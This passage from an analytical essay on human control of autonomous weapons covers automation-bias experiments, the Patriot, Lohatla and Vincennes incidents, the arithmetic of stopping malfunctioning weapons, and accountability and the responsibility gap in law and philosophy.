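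Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) counted errors in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

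Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but say that they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, but the difference remained after adjustment for this. The civilians also took part in 2022, before chatbots became common, though Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little for recognising aircraft.

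Their figure for algorithm aversion should be read with more caution. Both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this counts everyone who did not switch answers after correct advice, apparently including people whose first answer was already right. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which would give about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet and the machine agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their own answer.

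*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic targeting setting. Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when expected collateral damage was high. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

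This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they correct its mistakes, because comparing trust in two sources doesn't show whether people reject the strikes they should. An officer who is wary of every proposal raises v as well as d. In a comment on *AI for Military Support*, the security expert Schneier's (2026) blog post about the study, one reader also wondered whether the personnel had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny.

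Even experts can be misled by a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

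Other studies of experts are more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer.

How easily people can check the advice may explain part of the disagreement. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they rarely followed a wrong suggestion. Holbrook's participants had no way to check the advice and usually deferred to it. Mammograms fall in between, since the evidence is on the screen but interpreting it takes judgement. If this is right, an army can better predict whether a soldier will follow wrong advice from the evidence on the soldier's screen than from the soldier's general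 attitude to AI.

### Which measures reduce the bias?

Warning people that the AI can be wrong is the easiest measure, but it had little effect while people were using the AI in the experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, where participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns for which the AI gave wrong advice, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%, compared with 4% for people working without the AI. The warning helped more after the AI was removed, when warned participants repeated its mistakes less often, with an error rate of 15% on those patterns compared with 24% for unwarned participants.

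Another measure is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that this helped trainee teachers in an experiment. The aircraft experiments used the same order, which may be one reason the cadets did well. Real targeting software usually reverses it, since the software draws the analyst's attention to a target by proposing it. Holbrook's participants also answered first, so a prior judgement is not enough if it rests on weak evidence.

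A third option is to split up the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's two most likely answers became 17.4 percentage points more accurate on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer did not show this imbalance. In program C, one analyst might determine who now uses a certain phone and another what a certain building is for, without either seeing the target's score.

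Information about reliability may also help people who know how to use it. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

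In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the inquiry judged the system's criteria for such missiles too broad. The Patriot crew then sent a coded radio signal to the aircraft's identification friend or foe device but got no reply, probably because the device had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

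The crew did check the machine's proposal against other evidence, but all they had was the lack of an identification signal, and neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would send one. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it, but waiting would have been dangerous if the object really was a missile aimed at their radar.

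The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks but not to skies crowded with friendly aircraft. In the main phase of the war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged ballistic missiles nine times.

Those numbers make even a very accurate classifier unreliable. If the Patriot mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The e in the arithmetic is the share of proposals that are wrong, and it can be high even if the machine is almost always right about friendly aircraft. A crew told only that the system was 99.99% accurate would badly overestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

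The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation normally left the automatic settings on.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding the program right about 90% of the time. Some officers said they had spent as little as 20 seconds on a target before approving it, often just to confirm that the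 person was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A commentary in the legal magazine JUSTICE also points to standing procedures with several steps for confirming that a target is military, and stresses that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. But a later press investigation carried by the NZ Herald appears to contradict the military's denial, describing Lavender as a tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

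Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of 20-second reviews were probably wrong. Citing the *Washington Post*, they argue that the real issue was the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

If the first account is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. The number of wrong strikes is a separate figure, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The reported check could remove a woman listed by mistake, but not a man whose only link to a militant group was a shared name or a borrowed phone. Men presumably made up most of the list, and for them d would have been close to zero, however conscientious the officer was.

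In the second account, the problem starts earlier, when commanders accept a lower score. The program then lists more people, and the additional ones are more likely to be listed wrongly, so both N and e rise. An analyst who checks only whether a person's score meets the standard will approve these additions. To catch the mistakes, she would need her own evidence and permission to apply a stricter standard than her commander's.

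The Lavender investigation and *Black Box Warfare* could both be accurate, even though the first suggests hasty approval and the second suggests reluctance. A participant in an experiment considers a few cases with nobody waiting for the result, while the officers in the investigation worked through a long list in the first weeks of a war.

### Can a human check make an accurate system worse?

Davidovic argues that some weapons will work better without a human in the loop, such as ship defences that have to react faster than a person can. The worked example seems to support her even without time pressure. Program C alone is right on 900 of its 1,000 proposals, an accuracy of 90%. With the analysts, the army rejects 30 wrong entries and approves 855 valid ones, so it makes 885 correct decisions and accuracy falls to 88.5%.

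A review raises accuracy only if the analysts reject more wrong entries than valid ones, which means e × d must be greater than (1 − e) × v. When 10% of proposals are wrong, the analysts must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong entry as a valid one. With v at 5%, they would have to catch over 45% of the errors. If only 1% of proposals are wrong, they must be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong entry as a valid one. An accurate machine may also make its reviewers less likely to catch its errors. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

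Overall accuracy, however, treats a wrong strike and a lost target as equally bad. The analysts prevent 30 wrong strikes and lose 45 valid targets, so their work is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a lost target. For program C it surely is, because the army can often attack a lost target later and, as Shereshevsky points out, the law never obliges it to attack every lawful target. Analysts who can only reject entries from a fixed list also cannot add a wrong strike to it.

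Gun A is different because its valid targets are drones about to hit the base. If 200 drones attack over several weeks and the operator wrongly cancels 5% of the engagements, ten get through. The objection is strong for Gun A, unless the gun often mistakes friendly aircraft for drones.

A human can also do harm by attacking when the machine's information indicates that they should not. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation supports their main point, because the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A rule that allowed humans to stop attacks but not start them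 would prevent this type of error, but few navies would accept it for a ship that has to defend itself.

The most worrying case for program C is that the review changes what others do. Suppose commanders accept a lower score because they know that analysts will check the list, and the share of wrong entries rises from 10% to 15%. The analysts still catch 30% of the wrong entries, but 105 wrong strikes remain, more than the 100 that the original program would have caused without review. With d at 30%, the check does net harm once e exceeds about 14.3%.

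Human reviewers can catch a machine's errors even when the machine does better than they would alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing court rulings against parties who fail to respond. The AI did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement they checked, but reviewers who worked with it caught most of its mistakes and matched or beat it on most requirements. They could presumably read the documents for themselves, which program C's analysts can do only if the army gives them the intercepts and images.

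Davidovic argues that whether a weapon works better with a human is a question of fact, and that if it doesn't, safety is no reason to keep the human. An army could test the weapon with and without a human, counting wrong strikes and lost targets separately. The test would have to include the commanders who set the threshold, because testing only the analysts would miss the extra errors that the analysts' presence encourages commanders to allow.

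## Stopping a weapon that malfunctions

A malfunctioning weapon will probably go wrong again even after the operator corrects one wrong attack. The operator therefore has to shut it down before its next attack, or confine it to a place where it can do little harm.

### How weapons go wrong

The simplest cause of a malfunction is a broken part or a software error. Scharre cites estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code on average, and that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most are presumably harmless.

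A weapon with nothing broken can also fail when it meets conditions that nobody tested. According to Scharre, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line. The designers obviously knew that the line existed, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there. Better simulation may not solve this. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks, argues that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. The campaign wants many of the more complex weapons banned, but a 2015 report by the US Air Force's chief scientist also concluded that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all.

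An enemy can cause a failure on purpose by breaking into the software, sending the sensors false data or exploiting the weapon's predictable behavior. An enemy that learns which outline munition B attacks, for example, can give something else that outline.

Any of these faults can affect many weapons at once. If all guns of one model run the same software, an error in the guns at one base is also in the guns at every other base.

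### Four delays

To stop a weapon, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop it and send the command, which then has to take effect. At gun A, noticing may take longest, because a wrong shot looks like any other until someone checks what it hit. Deciding is fairly quick if the operator can act alone. The signal travels down a cable, and the gun then needs a few seconds to finish its burst and power down, but the command can't stop shells that are already in the air.

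The operator prevents any further harm only if:

notice + decide + transmit + take effect < time until the next harm

Suppose gun A starts mistaking friendly helicopters for hostile drones while a large group of helicopters is returning to base, and it engages a new one every 10 seconds. The operator takes 30 seconds to notice and 10 to decide to stop the gun. The command takes 1 second to reach the gun and 4 to take effect, so the gun stops 45 seconds after the first wrong engagement. By then it has engaged five helicopters, at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. If the gun had enough ammunition for 20 engagements, the operator may have prevented the other 15.

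| Gun A after the fault appears | Total delay | Wrong engagements, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator as described | 45 seconds | 5 |
| Same operator, instant signal | 44 seconds | 5 |
| Operator must first phone a superior, which takes a minute | 105 seconds | 11 |
| An alarm cuts noticing to 8 seconds | 23 seconds | 3 |
| No operator, ammunition for 20 engagements | No one stops it | 20 |
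| No operator, cap of two engagements | No one needs to stop it | 2 |

A faster signal would not help here, because the operator takes 40 of the 45 seconds. Even an operator who noticed the fault instantly would need 15 seconds to stop the gun, and it would make one more wrong engagement before it stopped.

The cap in the last row does not need an operator to stop the gun. The gun halts after two engagements and waits until a person allows two more, so a faulty gun can carry out at most two wrong engagements before it needs permission to continue. This works only if the counter is separate from whatever has failed, since a software fault that corrupts the targeting might also corrupt the count.

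The cap also interrupts the defence. If ten drones attack together, the operator has to renew the gun's permission four times during the attack, and an operator who learns to do this without looking loses most of the cap's protection. A higher cap interrupts the defence less often but permits more harm. A cap of six wouldn't reduce the harm in the first row, where the operator stops the gun after five wrong engagements, but it would help if that operator had fallen asleep.

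### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun went out of control at Lohatla, a South African army training ground, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15 others. According to the minister of defence, whose account appears in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), eight guns stood in a line facing north, 20 metres apart, on the first day of the exercise with live ammunition. Technicians had just finished repairing one of them. When it fired again, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left, which would have pointed it along the line of guns.

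*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the army's board of inquiry and a separate police investigation both blamed the cannon's malfunction on a mechanical fault and ruled out software and human negligence. A connection had broken between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The board had set up a technical committee to investigate the failure (Kirsten, 2008, *Accident investigation*). Early theories had blamed a software glitch, as The Register reported in *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007).

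Autonomous targeting, then, did not cause the accident, but the case is still useful for the delay condition because it shows how little time a supervisor may have. An officer reportedly risked her life trying to stop the gun and could not. The Mail & Guardian reported that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht wrote that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. Either was too short for anyone to notice the fault, decide what to do and shut the gun down.

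Richard Young, a defence IT expert whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disputed the official inquiry's finding that nobody had been negligent. Young was an outsider, but from the information he had, he believed that the gun's end-stops were missing. These fittings keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and he said they would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. If he was right, a simple limit on where the gun could point would have stopped it when the officer had no time to.

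### Why supervisors intervene late

Most malfunctions leave more time than that, but supervisors still often act late. The classic explanation is in the psychologist Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, she argued that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. People therefore can't reliably watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

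An operator who spends years watching a machine also gradually loses the skill to run the process by hand. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Operators also need to know what has been happening. Those who ran a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has very little information to act on.

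This matters even for gun A, whose operator only has to press a switch. The operator first has to recognise abnormal behaviour, which takes experience of how the gun normally behaves. Then, if the base is still under attack, somebody has to defend it without the gun's automatic mode. An operator who has never done that has a strong reason to hesitate before pressing the switch.

Displays can make the delay worse. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic system can hide a developing fault from the operator by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre describes, shows what can happen when they don't. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had responded, but none of this dealt with the problem. A repair tag covered the light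 that would have shown that an emergency cooling valve was closed. A second valve had stuck open, and its light had failed. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms.

More recent research on cars supports Bainbridge's point about vigilance. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers taking over from automated vehicles, summarises earlier findings that people can be slower to recognise hazards and make worse decisions after long periods of passive monitoring.

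*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) suggests another reason for delay. People who had supervised an exploring robot explained when they had stepped in. Novices waited for a clear sign of trouble, such as the robot standing still, and one said they "could have intervened quicker". Experienced operators gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw it failing or working inefficiently. One later thought the robot might have recovered if they had waited longer.

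These are people's own explanations of their behaviour in a task where waiting did little harm. Still, the habit of waiting, which is sensible with a machine that often recovers, is dangerous with a gun. The novices' cue would not help either, because a malfunctioning gun may appear active instead of standing still.

Training can reduce some of these delays. Bainbridge recommended simulators, and thought that the most reliable systems might need the most training because their operators get so little practice. She advised against making the real machine fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She concluded that the response to failures that develop within seconds has to be automatic. She argued that nobody should build the plant if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of a failure are unacceptable.

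### The damage done before someone regains control

In his 2016 paper, Scharre made this delay central to the risk of autonomous weapons. He treats risk as a combination of how likely a weapon is to fail and how bad the consequences would be. The consequences depend on the weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do before a human regains control or it stops by itself. Damage potential rises with the weapon's power, its rate of attack, the ammunition it carries, the area it can reach and the time until someone can intervene.

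He compares four weapons that attack radars, supposing that all have the same sensor and the same fault. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen. If it hits the wrong thing, they don't fire another. The Harpy, the loitering munition that most resembles B, searches for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A hypothetical drone with several missiles asks a person to approve each attack, and they can refuse the second after seeing the first go wrong. The fourth weapon, a similar drone that needs no approval, could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps over thousands of miles.

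A weapon can therefore fail less often and still do more harm. Suppose a gun whose operator approves every shot carries out one wrong engagement every 100 days, while an autonomous gun malfunctions only once in 1,000 days but then uses up its ammunition on 20 wrong engagements. Over 1,000 days, the operator-approved gun carries out 10 wrong engagements and the autonomous gun 20. With a cap of two engagements, the autonomous gun would carry out only two. Scharre uses the argument mainly to defend keeping a human in the loop, but with these numbers it supports a low cap at least as well.

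In practice nobody would know those failure rates in advance. Scharre recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman, investigating the Challenger disaster, found estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle that ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Even if an army can't estimate how often a gun will fail, it can count the rounds the gun carries, which is a good reason to limit the damage a failure could do as well as its probability.

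A malfunction is more dangerous when many weapons run the same program. Scharre argues that people in the same situation make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to go wrong in exactly the same way, but thousands of copies of one program may. He may overstate the contrast, since soldiers with the same training and displays can also share a mistake, though they can usually stop after the first disaster. In his view, the Patriot crews of 2003 failed to prevent two shootdowns but prevented many more. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* also lists the danger of high-speed attacks on friendly forces among militaries' own reasons for keeping a human as a fail-safe.

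The Lohatla gun, too, had a fault that other guns shared. According to the trade publication Army Technology, an inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type. Engelbrecht adds that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. After the accident, according to a parliamentary reply on the South African site People's Assembly, the military suspended the firing of all its 35mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, an order that no single gun's crew could have given.

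If an army has twelve copies of gun A, capping each at two engagements still allows 24 wrong engagements. To reduce that number, the army needs to give the first operator who notices the fault a quick way to warn the other eleven, or the authority to stop their guns directly.

### When munition B loses its link

An enemy can jam munition B by transmitting noise on its radio frequencies. The operator then loses both the pictures that might reveal a malfunction and the means of stopping the munition, so the first and third steps of the chain fail together. How the munition behaves after that depends on what its designer decided in advance.

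Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact. If it fails "safe", it attacks only targets that people have already approved. If it fails "dangerous", it can also use limited force to defend itself. If it fails "deadly", it selects and attacks new targets. Munition B is built to fail deadly, since it continues its search for up to an hour.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, would rule that out. They might accept supervision with a power to abort for weapons that defend an occupied base or vehicle, such as gun A. They think humans lack meaningful control over a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation, and they regard loitering as a reason for stricter control.

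An army that wants to keep B anyway can limit its search in advance by shortening the time, reducing the area or launching fewer munitions. It can also fit a mechanism that ends the search when the time limit expires. A self-destruct mechanism blows up the munition, while self-deactivation or self-neutralisation leaves it unable to attack. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS joins timely deactivation and such mechanisms with "and/or", which suggests that one could replace the other.

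Suppose an army launches 20 copies of B, all with the same fault, and every three minutes, beginning three minutes after launch, another one strikes a wrong vehicle. If the links work and staff need 14 minutes from the first strike to stop the rest, the munitions hit five vehicles. If the enemy jams every link from the start, they hit 20 within the hour. If the links are jammed but each munition deactivates itself ten minutes after launch, they hit three.

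In this case the time limit protects people better than a working link, even if nobody notices anything wrong. But the limit also applies to munitions that work properly. If all 20 had worked and had found real targets at the same rate, the army would have lost 17 of them.

Limits also leave risks that only a person with a working link could deal with. A ten-minute limit on the search doesn't protect a family who drive into the valley in the fourth minute. A boundary keeps B out of the next town only if its navigation is accurate, and an enemy may be able to falsify the signals it relies on. A cap on engagements doesn't restrict a single B, which has only one warhead. If a ceasefire begins just after launch, a timer won't end the search any sooner, whereas an operator with a link could call the munition off at once. When the search does end, a munition that destroys itself over a village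 may injure the people below.

A commander can partly make up for a lost link by choosing the place and time carefully. An unsupervised ten-minute search over desert with no civilians may be safer than a supervised hour-long search over a busy road. These limits on place and time protect people because the commander knew something about the area, and that knowledge gets less reliable as the search goes on.

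### Could an enemy jam or capture the stop?

A military planner might object that a remote stop is a weakness because it needs a radio link, which gives the enemy one more way to access the weapon.

The objection has little force for gun A. Scharre notes that the supervised autonomous weapons in use when he wrote were on ships, bases and vehicles with people present. Their controls were wired, and someone could walk over and disable the weapon if the software failed. He accepts that remote supervision is more vulnerable because it works through software, and a single intrusion could both start wrong attacks and block the command to stop them.

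Jamming and capture need different solutions for munition B. If an enemy jams the stop command, the army can't stop B, just as if B had never had a link. Jamming helps the enemy more if B needs a regular signal to continue, because blocking that signal disarms B. That design would make B nearly useless under heavy jamming, so an army would have reason to rely on short searches and small areas instead.

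Capture is more serious, because an enemy who could send B new instructions might turn it against the army that launched it. Scharre thought cutting the link for this reason would be "a strange choice", because malicious software can still enter during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, and without a link nobody could then regain control. He argued that cutting the link might make an intrusion somewhat less likely but could make the consequences of one far worse, so keeping it would probably be better. This is a judgement, since he gave no figures for how often either kind of attack succeeds.

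Designers can improve that balance by restricting what the link can do. If B accepts only an authenticated command to stop, an enemy who captures the channel can stop B but cannot redirect it. The army might well accept losing a munition this way in return for being able to stop one heading for its own troops.

Scharre also points out that jamming is rarely total. Capable militaries can use jam-resistant communications, though with limited range and bandwidth. To stay within range, the supervisor could sit in a vehicle closer to the weapon, but this puts a person nearer to the fighting, which reduces one of the main attractions of an uncrewed weapon. A stop command needs much less bandwidth than video, so it may get through when video does not. The operator could then stop B but would have to rely on someone else who could see the valley to know when to do it.

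## Holding someone accountable for the result

Corrections and stop commands will sometimes fail. When a weapon has hit the wrong people, somebody has to explain why, and may have to pay compensation, lose their command or go to prison. Human control serves accountability if it ensures that an identifiable person or state has to answer for what the weapon did. Someone can be held accountable without being guilty. A commander who has to explain a strike to an inquiry has been held accountable, even if she convinces it that she acted reasonably and receives no penalty.

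Suppose munition B has lost its radio link over the valley. Its software matches the outline of a school bus to its profile of a wheeled armoured troop carrier, and B destroys the bus and kills the children in it.

### What accountability requires

Six conditions have to hold before anyone can properly answer for the bus:

1. An identifiable person had the authority to launch B, to limit its search or to refuse to use it.
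2. That person knew, or could have found out, what B would probably do in that valley.
3. The person's decision contributed to the strike.
4. A record exists of what the person knew and decided, and of what B did.
5. A court, military board or other body can obtain that record and judge it.
6. The judgment has a consequence, such as a punishment, compensation, a new procedure or at least a public finding.

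An army can meet some of these conditions and still be unable to hold anyone accountable. It may train a commander thoroughly on B and give her full authority to refuse it, but if B's only data are destroyed with its warhead, nobody can later establish what happened. Even a perfect flight recorder does little to establish who is responsible if five officers each approved one part of the launch and none of them approved the whole.

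### Moral, criminal, command and state responsibility

A person can bear one kind of responsibility for the bus and not another.

Someone is morally responsible for a result if others can fairly blame them for it, even without a court ruling. On most accounts, they must have had some control over what happened, and either been aware of the risk or been careless in overlooking it.

Criminal liability for a war crime usually requires more. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, they must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The crime of attacking civilians requires that the attacker intentionally directed the attack at them, and the crime of causing disproportionate harm requires that the attacker knew the harm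 would be clearly excessive. A commander who knew only that B might hit a bus does not easily fit either description. However, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness towards civilians could be enough.

Command responsibility makes military superiors liable for crimes that their forces commit. Under the Rome Statute, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard, which could help in cases involving autonomous weapons, but only if someone under the commander committed a crime. B cannot commit one because it is not a person. The commander could therefore be liable if an operator deliberately sent B after civilians, but not if B picked the bus by itself.

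A state is responsible when its conduct breaks an international obligation. Its conduct includes what its soldiers do in that capacity, even if they exceed their orders. Responsibility does not generally require intent or fault, although a particular rule may. The state would therefore be responsible for what happened to the bus if its forces had failed to take feasible precautions, whether or not any individual was guilty of a crime. If they had taken every feasible precaution, the state could argue that it had broken no rule.

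| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | State of mind required | Example with the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Anyone with enough control and awareness | Intent, recklessness or carelessness | A commander who ignored a known risk |
| Individual criminal | The person who committed the crime or took part in it | Normally intent and knowledge | An operator who sent B after the bus |
| Command | A military superior | Knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime | A commander who let that operator do it |
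| State | The state | None in general, but some rules require one | A state whose forces never checked who used the road |

Armies also have their own disciplinary offences, some of which require only negligence. These can reach people whom the law of war crimes cannot.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create harms for which nobody is responsible, and called this a "responsibility gap". His argument concerned such machines in general and runs roughly as follows:

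1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has acquired from experience, and its makers did not write them.
3. Neither the makers nor the operator can therefore always predict or control what it does.
4. When it causes harm in a way they could not predict or control, we cannot fairly hold them responsible.

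Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He assumed that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers for the machine's own choices, especially if they had warned the army of its limitations. He argued that the commander who sent the aircraft did not choose the target either, and that her connection to what a weapon does weakens as it becomes more autonomous. The machine could be responsible only if it could be punished, which makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that if none of them can justly be held responsible, it is wrong to use the weapon.

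How far this applies to B depends on whether its software keeps learning in the field. If it does, each copy could come to behave differently from the one the army tested. If the software stays fixed after training, testers can at least examine the same program that will fly. They still can't try every combination of vehicle, light and dust, so a fixed program only narrows the gap.

### The decision to deploy

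In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) offers several replies, the best of which concerns the people who launch the weapon. They cannot know exactly what it will do at a particular moment, but they know that it is likely to behave in ways they have not foreseen and could use force wrongly as a result. If they launch it anyway, they impose that risk on everyone in the area. Whether they had good reason or were reckless, they made a decision for which they can be held accountable.

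Suppose tests show that B mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a military one, and that one civilian vehicle a minute passes through its search area. If B finds no real target first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle during an hour's search is 1 − (499/500)^60, or about 11%. In a ten-minute search, it is about 2%. The commander can't predict that B will hit this bus, but she can know the risk and cut it by more than four-fifths with a shorter search. An official who approves 100 one-hour launches on these terms should expect about 11 attacks on civilian vehicles, so that official can foresee the deaths.

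Leveringhaus's other replies are less helpful in the bus case. He distinguishes blame for past events from responsibility for future supervision, and argues that the gap concerns only blame. As he recognises, the duty to supervise suits weapons that someone can still control, and no one can control B without its link. He also questions Sparrow's premise about killing in war. On one view, an attack is permissible if its target has become liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat, whether or not someone can answer for the attack. This might justify killing a tank crew, but schoolchildren on a bus are not liable to attack.

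Finally, he points out that states fight most wars and can pay reparations. The United States compensated the victims of Robert Bales, a staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. If a state can pay for harm done by a soldier acting outside the chain of command, it can also pay for harm done by a munition that its chain of command used. Compensation meets part of what the bereaved families are owed, but they may also want to know who decided to launch B and why.

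Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, turns the reply about deployment into a set of procedures. He argues that humans always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activation and to base its policy on four pillars:

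- *Certification.* Operators would qualify through a course with academic requirements and evaluated simulated missions, and one organisation would be in charge of doctrine and training.
- *Authority.* Policy would specify which commanders could release which weapons. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
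- *Restrictions.* Staff would work through a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones.
- *Accountability.* Units would report and investigate mishaps, and the findings would go to everyone involved in developing the weapon, training people on it or using it.

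The restriction on wheeled vehicles would probably have saved the bus, which looks more like a wheeled troop carrier than a tank. But Deveraux warns that allowing attacks only on easily distinguishable targets, such as tracked vehicles, would make the weapons less useful.

Deveraux's framework does a good deal to meet the conditions of authority and knowledge, but less to meet the condition of judgment. He proposes that a lawful planning process by trained and certified staff should count as the human judgment that a launch requires. If the staff complete every item on the checklist and B still hits the bus, each of them can point to the checklist in their own defense. Deveraux wants outside technical experts to take part in the investigation, but it would remain within the military.

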